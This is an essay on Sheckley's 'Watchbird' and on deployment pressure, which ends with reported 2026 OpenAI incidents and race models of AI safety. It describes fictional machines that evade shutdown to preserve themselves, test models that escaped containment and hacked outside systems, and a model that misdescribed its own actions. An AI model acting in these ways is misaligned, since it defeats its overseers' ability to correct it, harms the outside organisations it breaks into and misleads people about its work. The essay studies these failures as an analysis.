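# Deployment pressure and dissent in Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird"

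## The first meeting: how the watchbirds were approved

Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" is a science fiction short story about flying machines that learn, which the US government sends out over every city and town to prevent murder. H. L. Gold published it in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, which he edited, with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller. Sheckley (1928–2005) was twenty-four and had been publishing for about a year. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance, a site about old magazine fiction, calls him *Galaxy*'s "comedian of choice" in the Gold years, and "Watchbird" is a comedy in which many people die. Frederik Pohl reprinted it in an anthology the same year, and Author Wars' *Watchbird* lists its next appearance in Sheckley's collection *Notions: Unlimited* (1960). The story is now in the public domain in the United States, and Project Gutenberg has the full text as an e-book,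 Sheckley's "Watchbird" (2009).

In the story, researchers have found that most people about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. A watchbird is a small flying machine that detects these signs at a distance and knocks the attacker down with an electric shock. Its learning circuits look for new definitions of murder and share them with all the other watchbirds. Seven companies build the machines, and at first violent crime falls steeply. Then the definitions broaden, and the watchbirds attack a slaughterhouse worker, a prison warden at an execution, a surgeon, farmers, and a driver who tries to switch off his engine. They come to regard themselves as living things and fight off the engineers who try to turn them off. As famine begins, the government has the companies build the Hawk, a second learning machine that hunts watchbirds. In the closing lines, a Hawk discovers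 that there are other living things to kill.

### Seven companies and a presidential order

The story opens in a room blue with cigar smoke, where the heads of the seven companies are waiting for a government representative. Most of them are in high spirits. One is shouting about the machine's durability, and another keeps trying to interrupt with the results of a test. The seventh man, Gelsen, shared this mood until a few days ago and thought of himself as a kind of saint. Now he reasonably suspects a catch, because the watchbird is a very new solution to the old problem of murder.

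The representative announces that the President, with the consent of Congress, has created a watchbird division for every city and town. The government will divide the country into seven areas, each supplied and serviced by one manufacturer. This gives each company a monopoly, which the representative defends by comparing it to telephone service. The President wants full service as soon as possible and promises the companies top priority on strategic metals and manpower. The president of Southern Consolidated, one of the seven, expects to distribute his first batch within the week. The other companies are just as ready, with factories that have been waiting for months for the go-ahead.

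All this is deployment pressure, meaning whatever pushes people to put a system into use before they have settled their doubts about it. Here it comes from a presidential order, production lines that have nothing to make yet, and the seven men's sincere belief that they are about to save the human race. Race dynamics, the tendency of competing developers to cut safety work for fear that another will finish first, cannot explain the hurry, because each company has a guaranteed territory and nobody in the room has a rival to beat. The government doesn't set a date either. A manufacturer volunteers the one-week figure himself.

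The representative is already closing the meeting when Gelsen asks whether the present model is the one they will build. The representative says that of course it is, because it is the most advanced. Gelsen stands up to object, and his colleagues glare at him. He begins by saying he is "one hundred per cent in favor" of a machine to stop murder. He objects only to the learning circuits, because they "animate the machine and give it a pseudo-consciousness."

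The representative answers with Gelsen's own testimony that without learning circuits the watchbirds could stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. Gelsen says he knows this, then raises a different objection, that there might be a moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that are rightfully man's. Another company president tells him that the watchbird will merely reinforce the decisions honest men have always made. The representative is kinder. He agrees that it is sad to put a human problem into the hands of a machine, but says that there is no other way to stop a murderer before he strikes, and that restricting the watchbird "on philosophical grounds" would be unfair to the many innocent people killed every year. He asks whether Gelsen agrees. "Yes, I suppose I do," Gelsen says unhappily, and the meeting breaks up.

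### How good was the official's argument?

It was a strong argument. Suppose that a thousand people a year set out to commit murder. Watchbirds without learning circuits would stop about 700 of them, and the other 300 would kill their victims. If the learning circuits can close that gap, leaving them out would let about 300 people a year die because of a scruple Gelsen cannot explain. Delaying the watchbirds altogether would lead to even more deaths, since no watchbird would stop any of the thousand during the delay. Gelsen cites no deaths that the circuits would cause, only his own unease. An official who sided with him would have had a hard time justifying that decision to the victims' families.

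Sheckley also gives some evidence for the official's side. Police stations had already tried an earlier detector that stayed on the ground, but officers could not get to the crime in time, so some experience supports the claim that nothing else would work. Roger Greco, a hired killer, is one of the missing 30 per cent. He feels nothing when he takes aim and gives off none of the usual signs. A watchbird finds him only because of information it received over the network, so his intended victim is saved by the circuits Gelsen wanted to leave out. The watchbird shocks Greco three times, the last time fatally, and the victim walks to his car without noticing anything.

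The lack of any other way to stop a murderer in time is a reason to have watchbirds, and Gelsen had granted that in his first sentence, but it doesn't answer his question about which kind to use. The companies could have released a model without learning circuits at once, saving most of the people the representative was speaking for, while they tested the learning model in a small area. On the figures above, delaying the learning model would have put 300 lives a year at risk, less whatever the trial saved, rather than a thousand. Nobody in the room proposes this. The company president's remark about honest men is even weaker, because a machine that looks for new definitions of murder is doing something other than reinforcing the old ones.

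Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* reproduces the whole exchange. One reader commented there that the representative's last line, "Don't you agree that I'm right?", is a loaded question. Gelsen would indeed have to speak against murder victims to say no.

### The talk with Macintyre

Gelsen leaves the meeting thinking that he may talk the matter over with Macintyre, his chief engineer, but his assembly lines are already running by the time he does. Macintyre was a consulting engineer on the original watchbird six years earlier and has been involved with the project ever since, but he "had never found it necessary to have an attitude" about it. When Gelsen asks whether there might be some danger in machine thinking, Macintyre assumes that he has the usual layman's fear of machines becoming conscious and deciding to rule the world. Macintyre replies that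 an M.I.T. calculator is much more complex than a watchbird and isn't conscious.

Gelsen half admits to the fear and feels ridiculous. He then makes the much better point that the watchbirds can act on what they learn, and that "No one is monitoring them."

Macintyre never answers this. Gelsen blurts out that he has been thinking of getting out of watchbird, something he had not realised until he said it, and the engineer goes back to the subject of consciousness: a watchbird has no more will of its own than a car or a thermometer. As for the learning circuits, the purpose is to stop every murder, and only certain murderers give off the signs. Gelsen calls the thing inhuman. Macintyre thinks that is its best feature, since nobody can bribe it or drug it. He then goes through the five conditions that the designers built in:

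1. The purpose of the machine is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. The machine can detect these by data that fit condition two.

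"You realize how foolproof it is?" Macintyre asks, and Gelsen supposes that he does. Yet the five conditions already allow the later disaster, because none of them mentions human beings. As long as a watchbird relies on condition three, it mostly targets human killers, because the researchers found those signs by studying murderers. Conditions four and five let it act without the signs and go by the definition in condition two, which also fits a man slaughtering a steer or a surgeon making an incision. Jesse Willis, who reviewed the story for SFFaudio, considers the difference between a killing and a murder its central question. The engineer who reads Gelsen the designers' answer would have taken a question about it seriously, but Gelsen does not ask one.

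Gelsen's confidence returns in two steps. While he is talking with Macintyre, his secretary tells him over the intercom that the reports on the first week of operation are in and look wonderful. After Macintyre leaves, Gelsen thinks briefly, decides that nothing could be wrong with the watchbirds, and only then sends for the reports. Later, when violent crime has halved and halved again and people can walk in the parks after dark, he is ready to admit he was mistaken. The figures are good evidence that the watchbirds stop murders, which he had never doubted, but Sheckley mentions nothing in them about what the machines had been learning.

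### Why the objection failed

Gelsen's objection failed partly for reasons outside his control. The President had decided, the factories were waiting, and the government representative had come to deliver an order. A better speech might have changed nothing. Still, Gelsen made himself very easy to overrule. He named no specific harm that a watchbird might do to a person. His worries about "pseudo-consciousness" and "moral danger" concerned what the machine is and who ought to decide, so they gave the official nothing to check. He also made no request, though he could have asked for a trial in one city, a month's delay, or permission to build the simpler model in his own area. With no request to consider, the representative could only sympathise with him or overrule him, and he did both.

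Gelsen then concedes aloud. To his credit, he tells Macintyre that he feels morally responsible because he manufactures the watchbirds, but the feeling doesn't stop his plant from filling its orders on time.

The scene is painful because Gelsen came so close to preventing the failure. He had picked out the component that would go wrong, though he is no engineer and by his own account has "just handled cost and production" and knows the circuits only generally. His remark about monitoring was the objection he needed, because it suggested a practical step, such as logging each new definition as it crossed the network and checking whether it covered butchers. But he made the remark in private, to an employee, after the machines were in the air.

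### What the builders had tested

Sheckley mentions tests in the story, but they are easy to miss, and another reader at Boing Boing wrote that its testing cycle "never passes the laugh test". A police captain tells his homicide detectives the machine's history as well as he can remember it from the Sunday papers. The scientists' first detector was too big to move around, so they built a smaller one and tried it in a few police stations. Officers kept arriving too late, so the scientists put the detector into a flying machine. The captain has also read "the test results" for the watchbirds themselves and gathered that they can sense a criminal in advance and stop him with a shock. At the manufacturers' meeting, the man who keeps trying to interrupt has tested the watchbird's resourcefulness.

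The builders had grounds to believe that the machine could find a killer and reach him in time, and its early successes proved them right. But Sheckley never shows a staged release, in which a few towns get the machines and the rest wait to see what happens, or any trial of what linked watchbirds teach one another in use. Gelsen's plant supplies the biggest cities first and the smallest towns last, but nobody pauses between deliveries to look at results. The most cautious person in the early part of the story is the police captain, who keeps a skeleton crew in Homicide "until we see how these birds do."

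A radio version, broadcast in January 1953 as the first episode of the series *Tales of Tomorrow*, added such a step. According to Tangent Online's *Watchbird*, a single watchbird passes its test before thousands of them fill the sky, but things still go wrong. Such a test would not have revealed the problem in Sheckley's original story either, because a single watchbird has no others to learn from.

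### Gelsen in reviews and on television

Reviewers have mostly passed over Gelsen. Matthew Wuertz, in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, February 1953*, does not mention him and found the theme of a device that works too well over-familiar. Theory and Practice's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a review on a University of Sydney blog, also leaves him out and treats the story as a warning about technological solutions and unintended consequences. The SFF Remembrance reviewer discusses him most fully, calling him the nearest thing the story has to a protagonist, a man with a bad feeling who cannot say how things would go wrong, and who "doesn't do much—not that he can do much." It is fair to say that Gelsen does little, but too generous to say that he can't do much, since he never tried asking for a trial. The same reviewer complains that it is hard to tell what Sheckley is for or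 against. The first meeting supports this complaint, because Sheckley gives the better argument to the side that turns out to be wrong.

A 2007 television version made the objector the watchbirds' inventor. Harold Becker directed it for *Masters of Science Fiction*, an anthology series that the American network ABC cancelled after four episodes. "Watchbird" first aired in Canada later that year, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Masters of Science Fiction*. Charlie Kramer (Sean Astin) has designed the watchbirds as unmanned military drones. Michael Neno writes in Film Review Central's *Masters of Science Fiction* that Kramer's boss, Ludwin (James Cromwell), and the government force Kramer to allow the drones' use in US cities.

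DVD Talk's review of *Masters of Science Fiction* gives more of the plot. The machines have done well overseas, and the President wants them at home to reduce crime and win votes at the next election. Abroad, they could tell friendly troops from enemies because the friendly troops had implanted chips. Nobody can implant a chip in every American, so the domestic watchbirds need entirely new programming that lets them decide for themselves whether to stun or kill. Their success abroad thus helps to justify releasing them at home, where the main safeguard is missing. The launch goes smoothly, but homeland security officials then keep demanding more from the program until it fails.

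Kramer understands his machine in a way that Gelsen never does. Bell (2008), in *Masters of Science Fiction*, describes Kramer as a scientific genius with a tortured past. The critic in The Bedlam Files' *Masters Of Science Fiction* complains that the script plays down the widening definition of murder in favor of a clichéd dispute between the inventor and his superior. The dispute may well be a cliché, but Sheckley's Gelsen has no such dispute, and after the first meeting he does not raise his doubts with the government again until the watchbirds are out of control.

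## The second meeting: the failed shutdown and the order to build the Hawks

Gelsen is still pleased with the crime figures when he gets the first report of harm. Macintyre comes into his office, looking annoyed and a little embarrassed, and tells him that a watchbird has knocked out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen guesses at once that the machines now count butchery as murder. He says, "Tell the packers to mechanize their slaughtering," and adds that he never liked that business himself. He does not report the problem to Washington or ask what else the watchbirds have learned.

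The Late Enlightenment's *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013), a blog essay on police drones in fiction, treats this reply as the story's best example of how a sudden increase in enforcement power affects people. One man disapproves of a whole industry and finds that he can force it to change, and the previously reluctant Gelsen doesn't seem to mind. The reply is also a poor solution. A mechanized slaughterhouse might get around the built-in definition of murder for a while, because that definition requires a living organism to do the killing, but it would still apply to the next farmer or fisherman. Gelsen later wonders whether the watchbirds can tell a murderer from a man doing a legitimate job. He decides that they can't and that the circuits may need a little ironing out, then goes back to his paperwork.

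By the time Gelsen and Macintyre next discuss the problem, watchbirds have broken up an execution and stopped a farmer from whipping his horse. Hundreds of complaints have come in, including a call from a fisherman whose family is starving, and Gelsen has stopped opening his mail. Macintyre has found the mistake: everyone assumed they wanted all murder stopped, and they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen answers that they would first have to know what murder is, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. Macintyre thinks this makes the problem too hard, since the machines only have to be told that some things that look like murder are not. He has a point, because a short list of exceptions for fishing, butchery and surgery would have prevented much of the early harm. But the watchbirds keep broadening their definitions, and no such list would have covered ploughing,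 which they later treat as an attack on the Earth.

### The weekly repair visit

Washington telephones during this conversation and orders a temporary shutdown. Macintyre says it won't be so easy, because the watchbirds have no central control. Engineers can reach each bird only when it returns to the factory for its weekly repair checkup, so they will have to turn them off one by one. Monroe, the manufacturer on the Coast, has already stopped about a quarter of its birds. Macintyre also thinks he can work out a restricting circuit, which would limit what the machine may count as murder. Gelsen replies bitterly, "You make me very happy."

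Later, Gelsen storms into his repair room to ask why nobody is turning the watchbirds off. The senior control engineer is lying in a corner, just coming round after trying to do so. His assistant, struggling not to shake, invites Gelsen to try it himself and doubts that any more birds will come. Gelsen protests that the watchbirds have no sense of self-preservation, then works out what happened. The watchbirds had not settled the limits of "living organism". When Monroe's engineers began turning some of them off, the others compared the data and concluded that they were living organisms too. They still have a built-in order to return for repairs, but the stronger order to preserve life now includes their own lives.

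The watchbirds could therefore be stopped only if they kept coming back, and stopping some gave the rest a reason to stay away. If the visits were spread evenly over the week, a quarter of the birds would have come in during the first two days, and the shutdown needed five more days. The network could pass on what had happened at Monroe's plant much faster than that. A switch that worked on every watchbird at once would have left none in the air to conclude that they should stay away. An earlier shutdown might also have succeeded, perhaps in the week of the slaughterhouse report, when the machines counted fewer things as alive.

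The missed visits also meant the engineers could no longer repair the design, because Macintyre's restricting circuit could only be fitted in the repair room. The Late Enlightenment describes the danger as one of enforcers who act on their own judgments at once and "can no longer be called back". The watchbirds did not quite fit that description at first, because their makers could still have recall them slowly, but this stopped being possible once the makers tried it.

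### The rabbit plague

Without repairs the watchbirds will wear out, which Macintyre first says will take six months to a year, then a year, barring accidents. Gelsen asks what people are going to eat in six months. When Macintyre suggests doing something fast, Gelsen says that instantaneously would be better. Macintyre has been thinking about Australia, where a germ that attacked only rabbits wiped out nearly all of them. "Work on that," Gelsen tells him, and sends him to set up an emergency conference with the other companies' engineers, which produces the plan for the Hawk. Gelsen later opposes the Hawks, but he ordered the work that led to them and wanted it done quickly.

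Macintyre's example was recent news in 1953, and he remembers it fairly well. The myxoma virus, released in Australia in 1950 and spread by mosquitoes, cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. It infects only rabbits and hares, according to *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range*. Scientists had checked this in the 1930s, when they tested how deadly the virus was and which species it attacked, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes. They then released it in the field, but it died out in country too dry for mosquitoes. When people blamed the virus for an outbreak of encephalitis in 1951, three scientists injected themselves with enough of it to kill at least a hundred rabbits, to show it was harmless to humans. *Myxomatosis experiment*,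 a page from the Melbourne medical research institute WEHI, tells the story of one of them, Sir Frank Macfarlane Burnet.

No source compares the Hawks with this history beyond Macintyre's own remark, but the comparison counts against his plan. He mentions that the germ attacked only rabbits, and then helps to build a predator with no such limit. The Australians didn't fully control their virus either, since the great epidemic began when it escaped from its trial sites. Their success wasn't permanent, because within two years the rabbits were evolving resistance and milder strains of the virus were replacing the original. The watchbirds also adapt, and start learning to take cover from the Hawks within days.

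### The official asks Gelsen what he would do

The government representative opens the second meeting by begging the seven manufacturers to hurry. The president of Monroe first wants the government to accept moral and financial responsibility. He says the companies do not feel responsible for "this unhappy state of affairs" because it was a government project. Gelsen reflects that a few weeks ago these men were willing to take the glory for saving the world. The representative says he is sure the question need not concern them now, praises the engineers, and authorizes the plan.

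Gelsen objects again. He says the plan will work, but the cure will be worse than the disease, and human problems can't be cured by mechanization. Monroe's president replies that he would enjoy hearing Gelsen philosophize, but people are being killed and there is already famine in some parts of the country. The representative then asks Gelsen, "What would you suggest?", which nobody asked him at the first meeting.

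Gelsen needs all his courage to answer. He suggests letting the watchbirds run down by themselves, which nearly causes a riot. He urges the others to admit their mistake and start again, using machines "but not as judges and teachers and fathers." The representative calls this ridiculous and tells Gelsen he is overwrought. The President orders all seven companies to carry out the plan, and refusing will be treason. Gelsen promises to cooperate to the best of his ability.

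The threat was legally weak. The US Constitution, reproduced in Annenberg Classroom's *Article III, Section 3*, limits treason to levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, and requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. A manufacturer who declined to build a machine would hardly fit that definition, unless a court accepted the watchbirds as an enemy power. Gelsen doesn't test this by refusing. His refusal would have removed only one of seven suppliers, though it might have forced the others to discuss what he was refusing to build.

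The meeting ends with an order to have the assembly lines rolling within the week, the same deadline that a manufacturer volunteered at the first meeting. The haste was originally meant to save lives with the watchbirds, but now it is meant to stop the watchbirds from taking them. The case for haste is stronger this time because the deaths are no longer an estimate. Homicide has risen by half because the watchbirds are busy guarding cars and spiders, and the watchbirds themselves have begun giving lethal shocks. But the evidence for Gelsen's side has grown just as much. At the first meeting he had only an unease about learning circuits, and since then the whole country has seen what such circuits can do with a loosely defined target. The others are no more willing to listen to him, even though he was right the first time.

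### A hunter with no limits

Gelsen later gives Macintyre the case for the Hawk's design. Remote control would have been too slow, and the idea was to get the watchbirds fast, which "meant no restricting circuits." The argument against remote control is reasonable, because a watchbird has electronic reflexes and fights back, and a human operator might well lose to it. In August 1956, three years after the story appeared, two Air Force jets fired 208 rockets at a runaway Navy drone over Los Angeles County without bringing it down. The rockets apparently started several brush fires, according to the newspaper report *208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane*. The drone crashed in open country when its fuel ran out. Gelsen wanted roughly the same outcome for the watchbirds, but people were starving while the watchbirds flew.

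The second step does not follow from the first. A circuit that confined the Hawk to watchbirds would not need a human operator and need not slow it down in a fight, but it would take time to design. Pullman (2020), in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, blames the omission on lack of time and concludes that the engineers had learned nothing from the watchbirds. That is a little hard on Macintyre, who on the day of the shutdown order had offered to work out a restricting circuit. He or his colleagues dropped the idea before the second meeting, and they gave the Hawks faster, more flexible learning circuits than the watchbirds had.

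### Would waiting have been better?

Gelsen's proposal to wait does badly given what the people in the room knew. Macintyre reports that the Hawks destroyed 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next. Sheckley gives the size of the fleet only as "thousands", but if there were 5,000, the Hawks would need about 70 days at the first rate and 100 at the second. Waiting would take about 180 to 365 days, so the Hawks would end the emergency at least 80 days sooner, and perhaps nearly 300. If Macintyre's figures cover only Gelsen's seventh of the country, the national rate might be seven times higher and the Hawks could finish in two weeks. During a famine, a difference of months could mean an enormous number of deaths, and Gelsen, who had asked what people would eat, came to the meeting without an answer.

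The estimate depends on the Hawks keeping up their rate. The second day's catch of 50 was about 69 per cent of the first day's 72. If the catch kept shrinking in that proportion every day, the total would level off at 72 ÷ (1 − 50/72), or about 236 birds, and the Hawks would never reach the rest. Two days are too few to establish a trend, and Macintyre is confident that the numbers will pick up. But he also says that each watchbird shot down "tells the others something."

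Gelsen makes his best argument after the Hawks are already flying. He asks Macintyre what they will hunt when they have got all the watchbirds, and Macintyre has no answer. Gelsen advises him to design something to hunt the Hawks, just in case, and points out that it will have to be even more self-sufficient. The Late Enlightenment likens the risk to an auto-immune disease, in which the body's defenses attack the body. Gelsen's question about what the Hawks will hunt next would have given the representative something to answer at the meeting, but Gelsen instead offered him a principle about mechanization and walked out wondering whether he knew what he meant. As with his remark about monitoring, he raises the useful objection in private and too late.

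The story proves him right almost at once. Pullman has the Hawks turn on people after killing most of the watchbirds, but in Sheckley's story a Hawk makes the discovery after only a few days, while closing in on a watchbird. On the assumed figures, Hawks destroying 72 watchbirds a day would have eliminated only about 500 of the 5,000 after a full week, so the country would have both machines to deal with. SFF Remembrance compares this ending to Sheckley's earlier story "The Leech", in which a short-term solution also seems likely to cause a bigger problem.

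Nobody at the meeting looks for an option between building the Hawks and waiting. The engineers could have built Hawks that ran for a week and could not recharge, or released a few dozen before the rest. They could also have tried to use the watchbirds' network. Monroe had switched off a quarter of its birds and might have sent one back with a corrected definition of a living organism, though it is unclear whether the others would have accepted it. Nobody mentions rationing or imported food, which the country would have needed under either plan.

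### Monroe's claim and the lawsuits

The representative never returns to the question of responsibility. The Late Enlightenment finds the story naive for paying so little attention to the interests of the program's backers, but those interests show at least in Monroe's speech. Each company had accepted a monopoly, and when the machines failed, the companies wanted the government to bear the cost. Gelsen thinks less of them for it. He calls himself as responsible as the rest of "the machine-worshipping fools", and later tells Macintyre, "It's me. It's everyone." Yet when several dozen lawsuits arrive on his desk, he forwards them to the government "with a prayer."

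In June 1953, four months after "Watchbird" appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dalehite v. United States*, a test case for some 300 claims totalling $200 million. The claims arose from the 1947 explosion of two ships loaded with fertilizer at Texas City, which killed more than 500 people. The fertilizer had been made at the government's request, to its specifications and under its control. A trial court had found the government negligent, but the Supreme Court held that it could not be sued, because the law allowing such suits excluded officials' discretionary decisions, and the decisions at fault had been made in planning the program.

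A presidential decision to put watchbirds over every town looks like planning of the same kind, so the courts might well have turned Gelsen's claimants away. The ruling did not settle what a private manufacturer would owe, so he could still have faced some of the lawsuits. The Texas City victims got their money only after Congress passed a special act in 1955, eight years after the explosion.

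## OpenAI in 2026: warnings, a release schedule and a cancelled model

Gelsen makes his two best objections in private, when the machines are already in the air. Two employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did better by e-mailing top executives months before some of the company's models got loose in July 2026. They warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the e-mails and described them in an article that The Straits Times also ran, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. "Overruled" would be more accurate than the headline's "ignored", since the executives gave a reason.

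OpenAI chooses its own release dates, as the manufacturers in "Watchbird" did at first. None of the reports on OpenAI mentions Sheckley, and the comparison is limited because the watchbirds did their damage after deployment, while OpenAI's models did theirs during the company's own tests. Trying the watchbirds in one small area first would have been the cautious choice, but a trial is safe only if it is well contained.

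### The signals before the breach

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that some agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In July, the models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of several other organizations.

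OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That wording is generous, because the staff on call had the June alert at the time and the two employees had warned months in advance.

OpenAI's explanation of the gap also supports the two employees. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not used it in the tests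 where the breach occurred.

OpenAI has responded to the criticism by saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times. Its critics dispute that it acts promptly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI disclosed the July breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

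Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's schedule therefore can't be the whole explanation. The disclosures don't show whether all three companies were hurrying or whether very capable models are hard to contain.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused only some of its work. Right after the breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for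 two weeks* (2026) also reported. The large run restarted on 28 August, but on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Meanwhile OpenAI had slowed work on Astra, its next major model, which had played no part in the July breach. The company announced on 7 August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI was possibly the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

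A second pause followed in September, after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives 20 September. The later date fits better with Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), which reported on 28 September that the pause had begun the week before. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access for its most advanced models. Both pauses are over. Neither stopped all training, and neither lasted more than about two weeks, apart from the hold on the largest run.

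### Three release decisions

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had built a test based on the July breach, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed and ran the test and had a product whose release depended on the result. Koch and his co-authors also note that OpenAI itself says Astra is harder to monitor.

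OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before other defenders. Sheckley's manufacturers could have done roughly the same by holding back the most dangerous feature, the learning circuits, and selling the watchbirds without them.

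The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release it because, according to the Associated Press, its researchers had raised security concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. The Associated Press calls the decision a delay and Stanciuc calls it a cancellation. "Cancellation" is more accurate, because OpenAI chose to work on making its next models safer instead of fixing this one for release.

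OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this time both were available to paying subscribers and outside developers on the first day. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, so a lower rating does not explain the wider release. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as the replacement for the cancelled model, customers waited less than seven extra weeks.

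The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra thus got the release stopped, which Gelsen never managed, and the company's loss was modest. They could point to tests the model had failed, and OpenAI could cancel a release on its own authority. By September the July breach was also public, and Altman was calling for a slowdown. The two employees who wrote the e-mails had none of these advantages. Unlike Gelsen, they made a specific complaint in good time to people who could act on it, but the executives still kept to the release schedule.

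### How a race wears down safety

Competition is the usual explanation for this kind of hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

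A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1/2. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. Its AI would now fail one time in a hundred, but that matters only in the half of cases where the team wins, so the added risk subtracts about 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do it.

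With *n* teams, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* adds *εse*/*µ* to a team's expected payoff and subtracts *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when these amounts are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. For the two teams above, *s* = 1/2. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4. Neither team has gained an advantage, because both have cut safety equally.

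The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, because a team that expects to win only one time in five has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. A higher *µ* makes it less dangerous, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, and halving it in the first case cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero.

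More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors find that the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and when everyone's capability is public, so does a leader with a close rival. The other patterns have exceptions. When enmity and *µ* are both low, public information can be safer than private information, and when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the risk.

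Sheckley's manufacturers have monopolies, so for them *e* is close to 0 and the model predicts total safety. They rush anyway. The model does not cover their case, because it assumes that teams understand the risk they are taking and accept it in order to win, and most of these men did not think there was much to be careful about.

The model also makes each team choose its level of safety once, with no chance to react to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and stop at any time, and information then looks more helpful. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. Faster information doesn't always help, however, because it can also tempt each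 firm to wait for the other to stop first.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can encourage a firm to gamble, while seeing that the rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. A later paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

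### The commercial pressure and the case for speed

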